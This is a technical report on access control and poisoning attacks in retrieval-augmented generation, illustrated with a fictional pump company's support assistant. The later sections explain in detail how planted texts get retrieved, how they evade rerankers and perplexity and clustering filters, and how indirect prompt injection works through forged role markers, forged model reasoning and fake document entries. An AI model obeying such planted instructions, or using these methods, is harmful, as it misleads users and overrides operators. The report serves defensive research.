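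The filter should also run before the reranker. Otherwise, text the user isn't allowed to see passes through the reranker and its logs. If an outside supplier runs the reranker, that text also leaves the company.

### Copied permissions and live checks

To filter within the search, the database needs its own copy of each document's list of permitted readers, and the copy goes out of date. Suppose Wexcombe copies permissions every night at two. If human resources removes a manager's access to a file at nine in the morning, the manager immediately loses the ability to open the original but can still get its contents from the assistant for another 17 hours.

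AWS and Microsoft keep different parts of the decision current:

| | AWS Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base | Azure AI Search (preview) |
|---|---|---|
| User's identity | Email address from the application | Signed token, which the service validates |
| User's groups | Copied at the last synchronisation | Looked up at query time, with some caching |
| Document's readers | Copied, then checked live for four kinds of source | Copied |
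| If a permission check fails | Leaves out the affected documents | Returns an error and no results |

The four sources with live checks are SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive and Confluence. After the search, AWS checks with the source whether the user can still open each document it is about to return, so a withdrawn permission takes effect at once. Someone who has just gained access must wait for the next synchronisation, because the filter has already excluded the document using its old copy of the permissions. This delay is safer than a delay in withdrawing access.

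A live check also filters results after the search, so it can leave the user with fewer results than they should get. AWS reports permission failures separately from searches that found nothing. Wexcombe should log the permission failures but show users the same message in both cases.

AWS offers no live check for its own storage service S3 or for custom sources, where the customer supplies the list of readers. Wexcombe's personnel system would probably be a custom source, so the company would have to write its own check for its most sensitive documents. AWS doesn't support permissions at all for crawled web pages.

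With Azure AI Search, the delay before the index reflects withdrawn access depends on where a SharePoint file's permissions are set. If the file has its own permissions, a change reaches the index at the next successful indexing run. If it inherits permissions from a folder, library or site, the index keeps the old permissions until an administrator explicitly requests a refresh. This affects administrators who restrict an entire folder, which is the natural way to withdraw access to many files quickly.

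Chunking can lose permissions too. Azure users who split documents must configure the indexer to copy sensitivity labels to every chunk; otherwise the service doesn't filter references to individual chunks. Microsoft also lists indexing features that leave document permissions out of the index. Azure supports up to 32 permission entries for a file in its data-lake storage and 1,000 for a SharePoint file, and may not enforce entries beyond the limit. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support* (2026) describes new tools for inspecting the permissions AWS has stored for a document, which would be useful in tests of isolation.

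Searching the source system directly avoids the need to copy its permissions. Microsoft offers this for SharePoint, whose own access rules then apply without extra configuration. A company that uses this gives up control over chunking, embedding and ranking, which seems worthwhile for a small set of very sensitive files but not for a large technical wiki.

### Groups inside groups

Permission lists usually name groups, because listing every employee on every document would be unmanageable. Let G(u) contain user u and all the groups that u belongs to, directly or through another group. AWS's rule for reading a chunk c is then

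$$c\in A(u)\iff \mathrm{allow}(c)\cap G(u)\neq\varnothing\;\;\text{and}\;\;\mathrm{deny}(c)\cap G(u)=\varnothing$$

In words, the user needs a match on the list of allowed readers and no match on the list of denied ones.

Suppose Wexcombe hires a payroll clerk through an agency. The clerk belongs to "payroll", which is part of "human resources", and to "agency staff", which is part of "contractors". A personnel file allows human resources and denies contractors, so the clerk may not read it. If the program looks up only direct memberships, it finds neither group and refuses access, which happens to be correct. If it finds that the clerk belongs to human resources but misses that the clerk also belongs to contractors, it returns the file. Missing a membership can therefore grant access that should be refused.

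gia_mondragon (2025), writing for Microsoft, counts nested groups among the things developers previously had to untangle in their own code and adjust whenever someone's role changed. It is usually better to store the group's identifier with each chunk and work out the user's groups at query time. If Wexcombe stored the names of all the members instead, one new hire in human resources would mean updating every personnel chunk.

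The identifiers must also be permanent. AWS matches users by email address, so if a departing HR manager's address goes to a new employee with the same name, the new employee can inherit access to the manager's documents. AWS leaves customers to detect this. The design in Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) uses account identifiers that stay the same when a name or address changes.

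### Checking rights again after a graph search

Some RAG systems add a knowledge graph, a network that links each chunk to the people, products and organisations it mentions. The system runs a vector search, then follows the links from the chunks it found to collect related ones. This helps with questions whose answer is spread over several documents, but it can also return chunks the user isn't allowed to see, even when the vector search filtered by permission correctly.

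At Wexcombe, the support agent's search might correctly return only the wiki page about the inlet valve. That page links to "P40", and "P40" links to the disciplinary note. The graph program can read the whole graph, so it follows these two links, or hops, from a permitted chunk to a forbidden one.

In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) identifies this as another confused deputy and measures how often it happens. The experiments used invented company documents, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and American companies' annual reports. Thornton divided each collection among four or five tenants, splitting the emails by department and the annual reports by industry, and gave documents sensitivity levels. The annual reports that tenants were forbidden to see in the experiment were in fact public.

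| Collection | Questions | Questions that retrieved forbidden items | Forbidden items per question | Share after rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | 350 | 95.4% | 16.0 | 0% |
| Enron emails | 200 | 69.5% | 7.1 | 0% |
| Annual reports | 200 | 8.5% | 0.4 | 0% |

Vector search alone, with a tenant filter, retrieved nothing forbidden from any of the three collections. The questions in the first row were ordinary, and nobody had planted any documents. Frequent links included the names of employees who appeared in several tenants' documents, as well as dates and sums of money that the software had wrongly treated as meaningful connections. A better embedding model raised the first figure to 99.4%, probably because more relevant starting chunks lead to more links.

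Some of the forbidden material also reached the answers. Thornton measured the extent to which names from forbidden items appeared in them, and the scores ranged from 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3 on the annual reports to 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the invented documents. Both models are old by now, but even if a newer model ignored forbidden text more often, it would only make such leaks less likely.

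The fix is to check the tenant and sensitivity level of everything the graph search reaches against the rights of the person who asked. The check added less than a millisecond. Thornton calls it per-hop authorisation, although the tested version lets the graph search finish and then filters the results. The names in the graph belong to no tenant, so the filter removes them all. The number of permitted items per question fell from 94 to 56, still far more than the 10 from vector search alone. Stopping the search at every failed check, as "per-hop" implies, would lose much more, because the search would never get past the names to the permitted chunks behind them.

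A correctly written check has to produce the zeros in the last column, because it removes items according to the same labels that Thornton uses to count leaks. The experiment is good evidence about where the check belongs, but it doesn't test whether the labels are right. Thornton also changed up to 5% of the sensitivity levels at random without causing a leak, but didn't change the tenant labels, which the check relies on most.

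Limiting the size of the graph search reduces leaks less dependably. In a set of adversarial questions, about 93% retrieved something forbidden with a cap of 100 items, about 66% with a cap of 50, and none with a cap of 25. The smallest cap worked only because the search ended before it reached other tenants' chunks, and in a graph with different connections the search might not end in time.

Thornton also proposes a finer rule, so far untested, that would label each name with all the tenants whose documents mention it. The search could pass through a name if the user's tenant is on its list, and would check every chunk it reaches through that name. The operator would have to update these labels whenever someone adds or deletes a document.

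### Summaries with several sources

Thornton doesn't count names as leaks, but each name enters the context with up to three facts about its connections in the graph, and those facts may come from documents the user can't read. Summaries generated from several documents have the same problem, since a single sentence can combine information from a wiki page and a personnel file.

As with chunks that have several sources, only people who may read every source may read the summary. This rule is safe but can make a summary nearly useless. If Wexcombe summarises all incidents with the P40 from the wiki and three personnel files, only human resources may read the result. The company would do better to produce one summary for all staff from the wiki alone and another for human resources from the wiki and the personnel files.

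A live permission check is also harder for summaries, because a summary has no file of its own in SharePoint. The system has to record the summary's sources and check each one. If a source becomes more restricted, the system must withdraw or rewrite the summary, since nobody can reliably remove a single document's influence from a finished paragraph.

### Cached answers

A saved answer can also reach someone who isn't allowed to read its sources. Suppose the HR director asks whether anyone has received a warning for resetting a P40 incorrectly, and the assistant saves its reply, which names the technician. An hour later, the support agent asks the same question. If the cache looks up answers by question alone, the agent gets the technician's name. The database filter can't prevent this, because the assistant answers the agent from the cache without running a search.

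A cache that matches questions by embedding makes the leak easier, since the agent doesn't have to use the same words. The mistake is the same as in an unfiltered search, because the cache returns answers based on how similar the questions are, without checking permissions.

Keeping a separate cache for each tenant stops answers from crossing between customers. Adding the user's groups to the cache lookup helps within a company, but it fails for personnel files, where access is granted to individuals. Two technicians can belong to the same groups and have no right to read each other's files. Wexcombe already needs a list of each answer's sources to handle deletions. Before reusing an answer, the assistant should check that the current user has the right to read every source on that list.

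A simpler policy is to save only answers whose sources are all open to every employee. Most repeated questions at Wexcombe are probably about the pumps it makes and can be answered from such sources, so it would lose little speed. The company would still have to discard a saved answer when one of its sources becomes restricted.

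## How attackers get text retrieved: the retriever and reranker

A planted text must meet two conditions to change an answer. The retriever must place it among the top k chunks for the question, and the language model must then give the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*. A text can easily meet one and fail the other. A forum post that only repeats the support agent's question will rank very high but contains no advice for the model to pass on. A persuasive false procedure for a pump that nobody asks about will never reach the model.

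### The score a planted chunk must beat

The retriever doesn't demand any fixed score. A planted chunk p only has to outscore the k-th best of the genuine chunks:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)>s_k(q)$$

Here s_k(q) is the k-th highest score among the chunks already in the store. In the four-chunk example from the start of the report, the scores were 0.95, 0.89, 0.76 and 0, so with k = 2 a planted chunk has to score above 0.89. Suppose an attacker's post has the embedding (4, 4, 7), whose length is 9. Its dot product with the question (1, 2, 2) is 26, so its similarity is 26/27, or about 0.96. The post takes first place and the older forum post drops to second. The page that says to close the inlet valve falls out of the results, so the agent loses that safety warning even if the model ignores the planted post.

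The size of the store has little effect on whether the planted post is retrieved. Adding a million pages on other subjects would not change s_k(q), because none of them would score near 0.89 for a question about pressure alarms. Ten more good pages about P40 alarms would do much more to keep the post out. Raising k makes the post easier to retrieve, since with k = 3 it has to beat only 0.76.

Attackers usually can't see the scores, but someone who can edit a document and question the assistant can find the threshold by trial and error. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated this in *The Silent Saboteur*. Their program starts with a document outside the top k, makes small edits, and uses the system's responses to refine them until the document enters the results and changes the answer. A Wexcombe employee could do the same by hand with a wiki page.

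### Five texts among millions

Most later work uses the PoisonedRAG attack for comparison. The attacker picks a question and the wrong answer they want the system to give, and can add five texts to the knowledge base. They can't read the knowledge base or query the system's language model, but they know the exact wording of the question. In the black-box version, they know nothing about the retriever. In the white-box version, they have its parameters, which is realistic if the operator uses a public retriever.

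Each planted text has one part for each condition. For the generation condition, GPT-4 writes about 30 words in support of the wrong answer. The attacker checks that a language model gives this answer when it receives only that passage, and tries again if it doesn't. This took one to three attempts on average. For the retrieval condition, the black-box attacker puts the question in front of the passage, because repeating the question makes the text more similar to it. The white-box attacker adjusts the words of that first part to raise the retriever's score further.

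Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three standard collections, with k = 5. The black-box results were:

| Collection | Texts in the store | Success with PaLM 2 | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% |

Knowing the retriever's parameters made little difference to the attack's success. Without them, the black-box attack still succeeded on 95% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset in a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, which is consistent with irrelevant documents offering no protection.

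The same study planted each part of the text on its own. On Natural Questions with PaLM 2, the results show why the attacker needs both:

| Planted text | Planted share of the top five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

The planted texts turned up for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions the attacker wasn't targeting, and changed none of the answers. A company that monitors the overall quality of its assistant's answers would therefore be unlikely to notice the attack.

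### Why five out of five is an easy case

In the main test, planted texts made up 96% of the top five results, so the model received almost nothing else. If an attacker plants N texts and the retriever returns k chunks, where k ≥ N, the attacker's share is at most N/k. Five planted texts can fill the top five, but at most half of the top ten and a tenth of the top 50.

When Zou and colleagues raised k to 50 on HotpotQA, the black-box success rate fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high for five planted texts out of 50. Many of the other 45 may be about something else rather than contradict the planted texts, which can still make up most of what the model reads on the question. A long context also takes more compute to process.

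The number of correct texts in the results therefore matters more than the total number. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAG Security Bench, which compares 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks were much less effective on its expanded versions of the usual collections, which contain more correct texts about each question. At Wexcombe, an attacker could much more easily poison answers about a new fault that only the forum discusses than answers to a question that ten wiki pages cover.

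The original test used models from 2023, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4, that are long out of date, but the attack still works on some newer ones. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG on two newer models using HotpotQA, with ten planted texts per question. The attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 61% against Claude Haiku 4.5, even with a filter that removes statistical outliers. These figures are only loosely comparable with the older ones, because the earlier test had no filter and counted successes differently. Both newer models are also small, and larger ones may resist better.

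### Known questions and unknown ones

Users don't all phrase a question the same way. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. Confundo's tests, described in the section on chunking, showed much larger drops for earlier attacks. PoisonedRAG's use of five planted texts may explain some of the difference, because the attack can still work if one or two aren't retrieved. After rewording, 83% of the top five retrieved texts were still planted ones.

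*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* argues that attacks on known questions need unrealistic access, because the attacker would have to watch conversations in real time and insert a text before the system answers. It adds that an operator could stop this by freezing the data. The objection is fair for a general assistant that might be asked anything, but it is less convincing for a support desk, where people ask the same questions about the same pumps every week and a former Wexcombe employee could write down twenty of those questions from memory.

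The DirtyRAG attack needs neither the question nor access to the system's components. *MIRAGE* (2025) presents another such attack and criticises earlier tests for relying on simple factual questions, such as those in Natural Questions and HotpotQA. An attacker also has to know where to put the text. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) points out that assistants that cite their sources show outsiders which websites to target.

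The most detailed measurements of how much the attacker needs to know come from Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. Their attack, GASLITE, starts from a sample Q of questions on a subject and searches for a text p that scores well against all of them. Using the dot product, the average score is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}=\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{q}\Big)\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

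so the attacker only needs a text whose embedding points towards the average question. Suppose staff ask about pressure alarms, with the embedding (1, 2, 2), and about noisy pumps, with (2, 1, 2). Their average points in the direction (3, 3, 4). A text with that embedding has a similarity of 0.97 to both questions. In the four-chunk store it would rank first for each, although it repeats neither.

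The Black-Hole Attack used the same geometry, but its attacker wrote vectors straight into the database. A forum customer can only write text, so GASLITE has to find words that produce the right vector. It keeps the attacker's message fixed, adds 100 tokens after it, and replaces those tokens step by step to raise the score. This requires the embedding model's parameters, which anyone can download if the model is open. Wexcombe rents its embedding model, so an attacker would have to use a similar model or pay to test many variants on the same service.

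Ben-Tov and Sharif planted texts among the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO and tested nine retrievers:

| What the attacker knows | Planted texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | First place for every question, on all nine retrievers |
| The topic, with sample questions | 10 | In the top ten for over half of new questions, on six of the nine |
| Only a broad sample of questions | 100 | In the top ten for 5 to 20% of new questions, on most retrievers |

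The study measured retrieval, not how often a language model would have repeated the message. Still, ten texts among 8.8 million are only about one in a million, and an attacker who wants to damage one product or person rarely needs more than the topic.

Results in these tests depend heavily on the retriever. On Contriever, the default retriever in the PoisonedRAG study, a single planted text reached the top ten for every new question on a topic. Tests on Contriever alone may therefore overstate how vulnerable retrievers are in general, although PoisonedRAG also worked on another retriever, ANCE. Models that rank by dot product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity. An attacker can raise a dot-product score by finding a text with a longer vector, but cosine similarity divides out the length. The measure hardly mattered for PoisonedRAG, because a text containing a copy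 of the question scores well on either.

### Changing the question

An attacker who can influence the question may not need such carefully tuned text. But *BiRD* (2026), which proposes a ranking-based defence, says attackers often struggle to access users' questions and more often plant documents. Similarly, RAG Security Bench leaves out PR-Attack because that attack depends on inserting a trigger into the user's question.

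Wexcombe's support agents might give attackers this access without realising it. If an agent pastes a customer's email into the assistant, the customer has written most of the question. Suppose the customer complains of "grey valve syndrome", a name they invented and also used in a forum post. No genuine page contains that name, so few are likely to match the question as closely as the post does.

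Many assistants also have a language model turn a follow-up such as "and after a power cut?" into a complete question, using the conversation so far. Earlier answers in that conversation may repeat phrases from a planted text. If the model copies one of those phrases into the new question, it can steer the next search towards another text by the same attacker.

Wexcombe should log the rewritten question beside the original and search with both. The log makes the steering visible, and searching with both gives the genuine pages another chance to appear. The permission filter still applies, so a manipulated question can't retrieve files the agent isn't allowed to read. *Disarm-RAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies a separate danger, tampering with the retriever model.

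### Keyword search and combined search

Keyword search ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. The usual formula, BM25, is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,c)=\sum_{t\in q}w_t\,\frac{f_t\,(a+1)}{f_t+a\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|c|}{L}\right)}$$

For each word t in the question, the weight w_t is higher for rarer words, and f_t is the number of times t occurs in chunk c. The chunk's length is |c|, the average chunk length is L, and the operator sets the constants a and b. Repeating "P40" fifty times gains an attacker little, because the fraction cannot exceed a + 1. But a text that copies the question contains every word of it, so PoisonedRAG's simplest trick also suits keyword search.

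The random-looking words that GASLITE adds to a text are tuned to an embedding model and don't raise its keyword score. Combining embedding and keyword search can therefore push the planted text down the results. A common method gives each chunk 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and adds them up. A planted text that ranks first by embedding but doesn't appear in the keyword list gets 1/61, or about 0.016 points. A genuine page that ranks 30th in both lists gets 2/90, or about 0.022, and so ranks higher. An attacker who knows about the keyword search can include words that are likely to appear in the question.

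The protection disappears if the system sends every chunk from both lists to a reranker, because a planted text then needs to rank high in only one list.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, compared the two kinds of search using their own attack and a reranker. Switching from Contriever to BM25 lowered the attack's success rate from 72% to 49% on Natural Questions, from 53% to 44% on MS MARCO, and from 73% to 68% on HotpotQA. They attribute the drop to BM25's reliance on matching words, but their planted texts contain the whole question, so BM25 should have found them easily. Perhaps BM25 also supplied better genuine passages for the reranker to choose from.

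### What a reranker stops

A reranker can detect when a passage doesn't fit the question it supposedly answers, because it processes the two together. Yang and colleagues tested how well this works against planted text. Their retriever fetched 100 candidates, and a small reranker called MiniLM kept five. They had fine-tuned MiniLM on 1,000 ordinary questions, with no examples of attacks. They also added the user's question to every candidate before reranking, so that copying the question gave planted text no advantage.

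On 500 other questions from Natural Questions, with five planted texts each and Llama 3 8B as the language model, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | Without a reranker | With the reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction to give the wrong answer | 67% | 2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73% | 35% |
| CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated | 86% | 3% |
| P²A, written to suit rerankers | 92% | 63% |
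| P³A, also tuned on this reranker | 82% | 72% |

The first three rows are encouraging, especially because the reranker also made ordinary answers slightly more accurate. The last two attacks come from the same study. For P²A, a language model writes a short, encyclopedia-style passage that opens with the wrong answer and stays on the subject. The attacker needs no access to the system's models. P³A then changes about five characters per passage, chosen by testing which changes raise the reranker's score. With only one planted text per question, P³A succeeded 59% of the time on Natural Questions and 32% on MS MARCO.

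An attacker can download the same public reranker that Wexcombe uses and practise attacks on it. Further training on company data would make the two copies differ, but probably not enough to stop the attack. When Yang and colleagues tuned P³A on MiniLM and tested it on a different reranker, ELECTRA, its success rate on HotpotQA fell only from 73% to 66%.

Adding a reranker alone may not bring even the improvement seen against older attacks. Jung and colleagues tested one against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with the similar Llama 3.1 8B, and the attack succeeded 65% of the time instead of 35%. They explain that the copied question makes a planted text look more relevant to the reranker. Yang and colleagues had removed that advantage by adding the question to every candidate. Their extra training may also have helped, and Jung and colleagues planted ten texts instead of five. An operator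 who wants Yang and colleagues' better result should copy their whole procedure. Fetching more candidates also helps a little. With 100 instead of 40, P²A's success rate fell from 76% to 63%, because the reranker had more genuine passages to choose from.

### Filtering out odd wording

Text that a program has tuned to an embedding model often reads like nonsense. Filters measure this with perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict:

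$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\Big)$$

N is the number of tokens in the text x, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30.

A perplexity filter works against GASLITE's original texts. But when Ben-Tov and Sharif also optimised the texts for low perplexity, the new ones passed the filter and kept most of their success. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts each consist of a normal question and a paragraph written by GPT-4, and Zou and colleagues could not filter them out without discarding much of the clean text too. DirtyRAG, however, reports that for existing attacks, a simple perplexity filter given one planted and one clean text can identify the planted one at least nine times out of ten. Its result may differ from PoisonedRAG's because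 "existing attacks" include both strings of odd words and fluent paragraphs.

P²A is closer to what a careful attacker would write. Its texts had an average perplexity of 55 on Natural Questions, against 32 for clean ones, but the two ranges overlapped so much that no threshold separated them well. Filtering would be even harder for Wexcombe, because genuine pages full of part numbers and error codes are also hard to predict. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of clean chunks in a store of 10,000, someone has to review 500 chunks.

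Removing duplicates is even less useful. When Zou and colleagues deleted texts with identical hashes, PoisonedRAG's success rate didn't change, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently.

### Filters based on similarity

A simple filter can remove any retrieved chunk that nearly repeats the user's question. In tests by Jung and colleagues, this cut PoisonedRAG and the other earlier attacks to below 12% on every model and collection. It had little effect on ordinary answers, since few passages in those collections repeat a full question. But the best thread on a support forum may well be titled "How do I clear a pressure alarm on a P40?", and so may an entry on an FAQ page. Wexcombe could delete the matching sentence and score the rest again, instead of discarding the whole chunk.

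CamoDocs avoids this filter by leaving the question out. For each planted text, a language model writes a genuine passage on the subject and a false one, and the attacker joins pieces of the two. The genuine pieces help the text get retrieved and make it look harmless. A program then replaces some words in the genuine pieces to push their embeddings apart, because clustering filters detect tight groups of similar texts. The program uses a stand-in embedding model, so the attacker doesn't need access to the real one.

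The attack success rates below are for HotpotQA, with ten planted texts per question:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, GPT-5.4-mini | CamoDocs, GPT-5.4-mini | PoisonedRAG, Claude Haiku 4.5 | CamoDocs, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove chunks that repeat the question | 9% | 76% | 2% | 72% |
| Remove outliers among the embeddings | 62% | 76% | 61% | 72% |
| Have a language model judge each chunk | 63% | 70% | 65% | 68% |
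| Rerank | 61% | 57% | 63% | 45% |
| Remove tight clusters (TrustRAG) | 6% | 24% | 4% | 8% |

CamoDocs gives up some retrieval strength for this disguise. In Jung and colleagues' tests of three open models on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG did better than CamoDocs against most of these defences and failed mainly when the filter checked for the question or for clusters. On MS MARCO, CamoDocs succeeded only 26 to 28% of the time when the filter checked for the question, about as often as against the other filters. An attacker who doesn't know which filters the operator uses would find it hard to choose between the two attacks.

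The texts are also less natural than the name suggests. A step that rejects the strangest replacement words reduced their average perplexity from 739 to 401, but clean passages in the study by Yang and colleagues averaged between 32 and 45 on the same model, GPT-2. Those passages came from other collections, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A perplexity filter might catch many of these texts, but the main comparison of seven defences did not include one. P²A's texts read well but contain the question. Combining a perplexity filter with one that checks for the question would at least force an attacker to write text that avoids both problems.

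### What clustering costs

TrustRAG was the strongest defence in the table. It shares its name with the document-scoring committee described under ingestion but works differently. It removes groups of retrieved texts whose embeddings are unusually close together, then removes texts that conflict with the language model's internal knowledge.

Both steps can delete good evidence. Correct pages about the same valve also resemble one another, and a model can't know from its training what Wexcombe's engineers decided last week. Jung and colleagues measured the damage with no attack under way, using Llama 3.1 8B:

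| Collection | Retrieved texts removed | Accuracy without TrustRAG | Accuracy with TrustRAG | Accuracy with no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 13% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| NeoQA | 91% | 29% | 6% | 3% |

NeoQA consists of invented events, so a model must get its answers from the documents. HotpotQA is old and draws on Wikipedia, and the model could answer over a third of its questions without any documents. A defence that deletes most of the evidence therefore looks much less harmful on HotpotQA than it would in a company. Wexcombe's wiki is like NeoQA, since few models will have learned about the P40 in training.

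Stricter filtering is also slow. In tests by Yang and colleagues, TrustRAG lowered P³A's success rate from 72% to 48% but raised the time to answer 100 questions from 3.4 minutes to 16.8.

### What a relevance score certifies

A relevance score is one model's estimate of how well a text matches a question. The retriever and the reranker calculate it from the words alone, so an engineer's correction to the valve procedure and a stranger's false version of it can get almost the same score. Even a very high score doesn't show that a text can be trusted, since the easiest way to get one is to copy the question. Better rerankers and filters make planted text less likely to reach the model that writes the answer, but they can't guarantee to keep it out.

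Code can limit how many chunks each source contributes. Wexcombe could rank the wiki and the forum separately, then take the four best wiki chunks and no more than one forum post. Five planted posts could then no longer fill the context, and no forum post could push out the page about the inlet valve, however high its score. The limit works however the posts are worded, provided the source labels are correct and the wiki doesn't display forum posts as its own text.

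Allowing only one forum post makes the results less relevant when customers discover a fault before the engineers do, because the other four places then go to pages that are less useful for the question. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from planting text in the wiki, and the one remaining forum post may still affect the model's answer.

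## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Even if Wexcombe allows only one forum post into the context, that post can contain bad advice and also an instruction to the language model, such as to open a ticket that orders the customer a free pump. If the model follows the instruction, the customer can use the ticket queue through the assistant, despite having no direct access to it.

Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in content that a model later reads and may obey. The attacker can hide them with the tricks described under ingestion, but visible instructions can also work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, or getting a model to violate its safety policies. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this attack, because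 opening a ticket is one of the assistant's normal jobs.

### How the context comes together

When the support agent asks about the pressure alarm, the assistant's code joins several pieces of text end to end:

$$x=s\,\Vert\,\ell_1\,\Vert\,c_1\,\Vert\cdots\Vert\,\ell_k\,\Vert\,c_k\,\Vert\,q$$

Here s stands for the company's instructions, c₁ to c_k for the retrieved chunks and q for the question. Each ℓ is a label that the code puts in front of a chunk, such as its title and source. A tokenizer turns x into a single list of tokens, and the language model then generates the answer y one token at a time:

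$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A language model predicts each new token from all the tokens before it, and the formula for this prediction has no term for who wrote a token or whether its author is allowed to give the model instructions. If the context contains 400 tokens of company instructions, five retrieved chunks of 128 tokens each and a 12-token question, the retrieved text makes up about 61% of it.

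Chat models also use special tokens to mark the start and end of the company's instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of tools such as search. The software that runs the model inserts these tokens and can encode any imitation in a document as ordinary characters, so a forum customer can't produce a genuine one. Labels that Wexcombe's code writes, such as "Document 3, source: forum", are ordinary text that anyone can imitate.

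Even a genuine role marker affects the answer only as far as the model has learned in training to respond to it. No code checks the marker while the model computes an answer, unlike a file's permissions, which an operating system checks when a program opens the file.

### Text that sounds like the user

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models respond to these markers. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the markers differed between roles, the probe could learn only their effect.

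They then took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages inside the markers for tool results. On four models, the probe still gave the "user" role an average probability of 76 to 88%, and "tool" never exceeded 20%. These models represent text that sounds like a user's much as they represent text from a user, whatever markers surround it.

Simply stating a role also affects whether an injected command succeeds. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to upload a secret file. They framed the command in 212 ways, some of which stated that the user had written it. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest "user" scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

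Imitating the model's own reasoning worked best. Plain commands in a web page succeeded no more than 2% of the time against most of the tested agents, and 26% of the time against the weakest. Adding forged reasoning in favour of the command raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones. Rewording the forgeries to remove the model's typical style while keeping the argument cut their success rate from 61% to 10%.

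The probes ran on only four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how the largest current systems work internally. But they suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on role markers to control which instructions a model follows. Many simple RAG programs also use the wrong marker, because they paste retrieved chunks into the user's message.

### A document inside a document

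An attacker can also imitate the labels between chunks. *False RAG Entry Injection*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes text inside one chunk that poses as a separate retrieved document. The attacker may also be able to forge the false document's title, author and date.

Suppose a customer's forum post begins with a normal question about the P40. Halfway down, the post has a line that looks like the end of the document, followed by the heading "Service bulletin 23, engineering department" and a false procedure. The database stores the post as one forum record, but the model receives what looks like a forum post and an official bulletin. The customer has got around the purpose of the limit of one forum post per answer, even though the system still enforces it.

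MITRE adds that a false entry gets past data monitoring tools and that nobody can delete it directly. An administrator who looks up bulletin 23 will find no such record. To remove the false entry, they have to find out that its text came from forum post 8812 and withdraw that post.

An application can partly prevent retrieved text from imitating the labels that separate chunks. It can pass each chunk as a field in a structured format and escape any characters that would end the field, so that another program could always tell where the chunk stops. It can also put a new random string in the real labels for every request, which a customer who wrote a post earlier couldn't have guessed. The model may still treat a false heading inside a chunk as real, because it doesn't parse the format as a program would.

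A more dependable check is to have the model cite chunks only by number. Code then looks up each number in the metadata and displays the real title and source. The support agent would see "Forum post 8812" under the false procedure, even if the answer attributes it to the engineering department.

### From a search engine to an inbox

Greshake and colleagues brought the attack to wide attention in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one demonstration, which used a mock search engine built on GPT-4, an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article led the model to run a search that returned a second instruction. A filter that examines one document at a time could miss such an attack, because neither document has to contain all of it. In another demonstration, the model decoded and followed an instruction in an encoding that most people can't read.

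These demonstrations showed what a model might do with hostile text, but not how often ordinary questions would retrieve it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Chang, Bao and colleagues criticise later work for skipping the retrieval step. Some tests put the attack in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email. Others searched a collection that contained only the hostile text.

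Chang and colleagues used 11 public collections with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one text containing an instruction to answer "Yes" to any question. They counted retrieval as successful if the planted text ranked in the top five. The attacker could not see the collection or the inside of any model, but could pay to embed text with the embedding model used for retrieval.

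Some versions of the planted text had a short string of tokens before the instruction. A program chose these tokens by trying many combinations and keeping those that raised the text's similarity to the question. The search took at most 150,000 requests to the embedding model and cost about 21 cents per question with OpenAI's model.

| Text in front of the instruction | How often it reached the top five |
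|---|---|
| None | Never, in any collection |
| The user's question | Less often than with chosen tokens, about 20% on the ArguAna collection |
| 5 to 10 chosen tokens | Nearly always, on seven collections |
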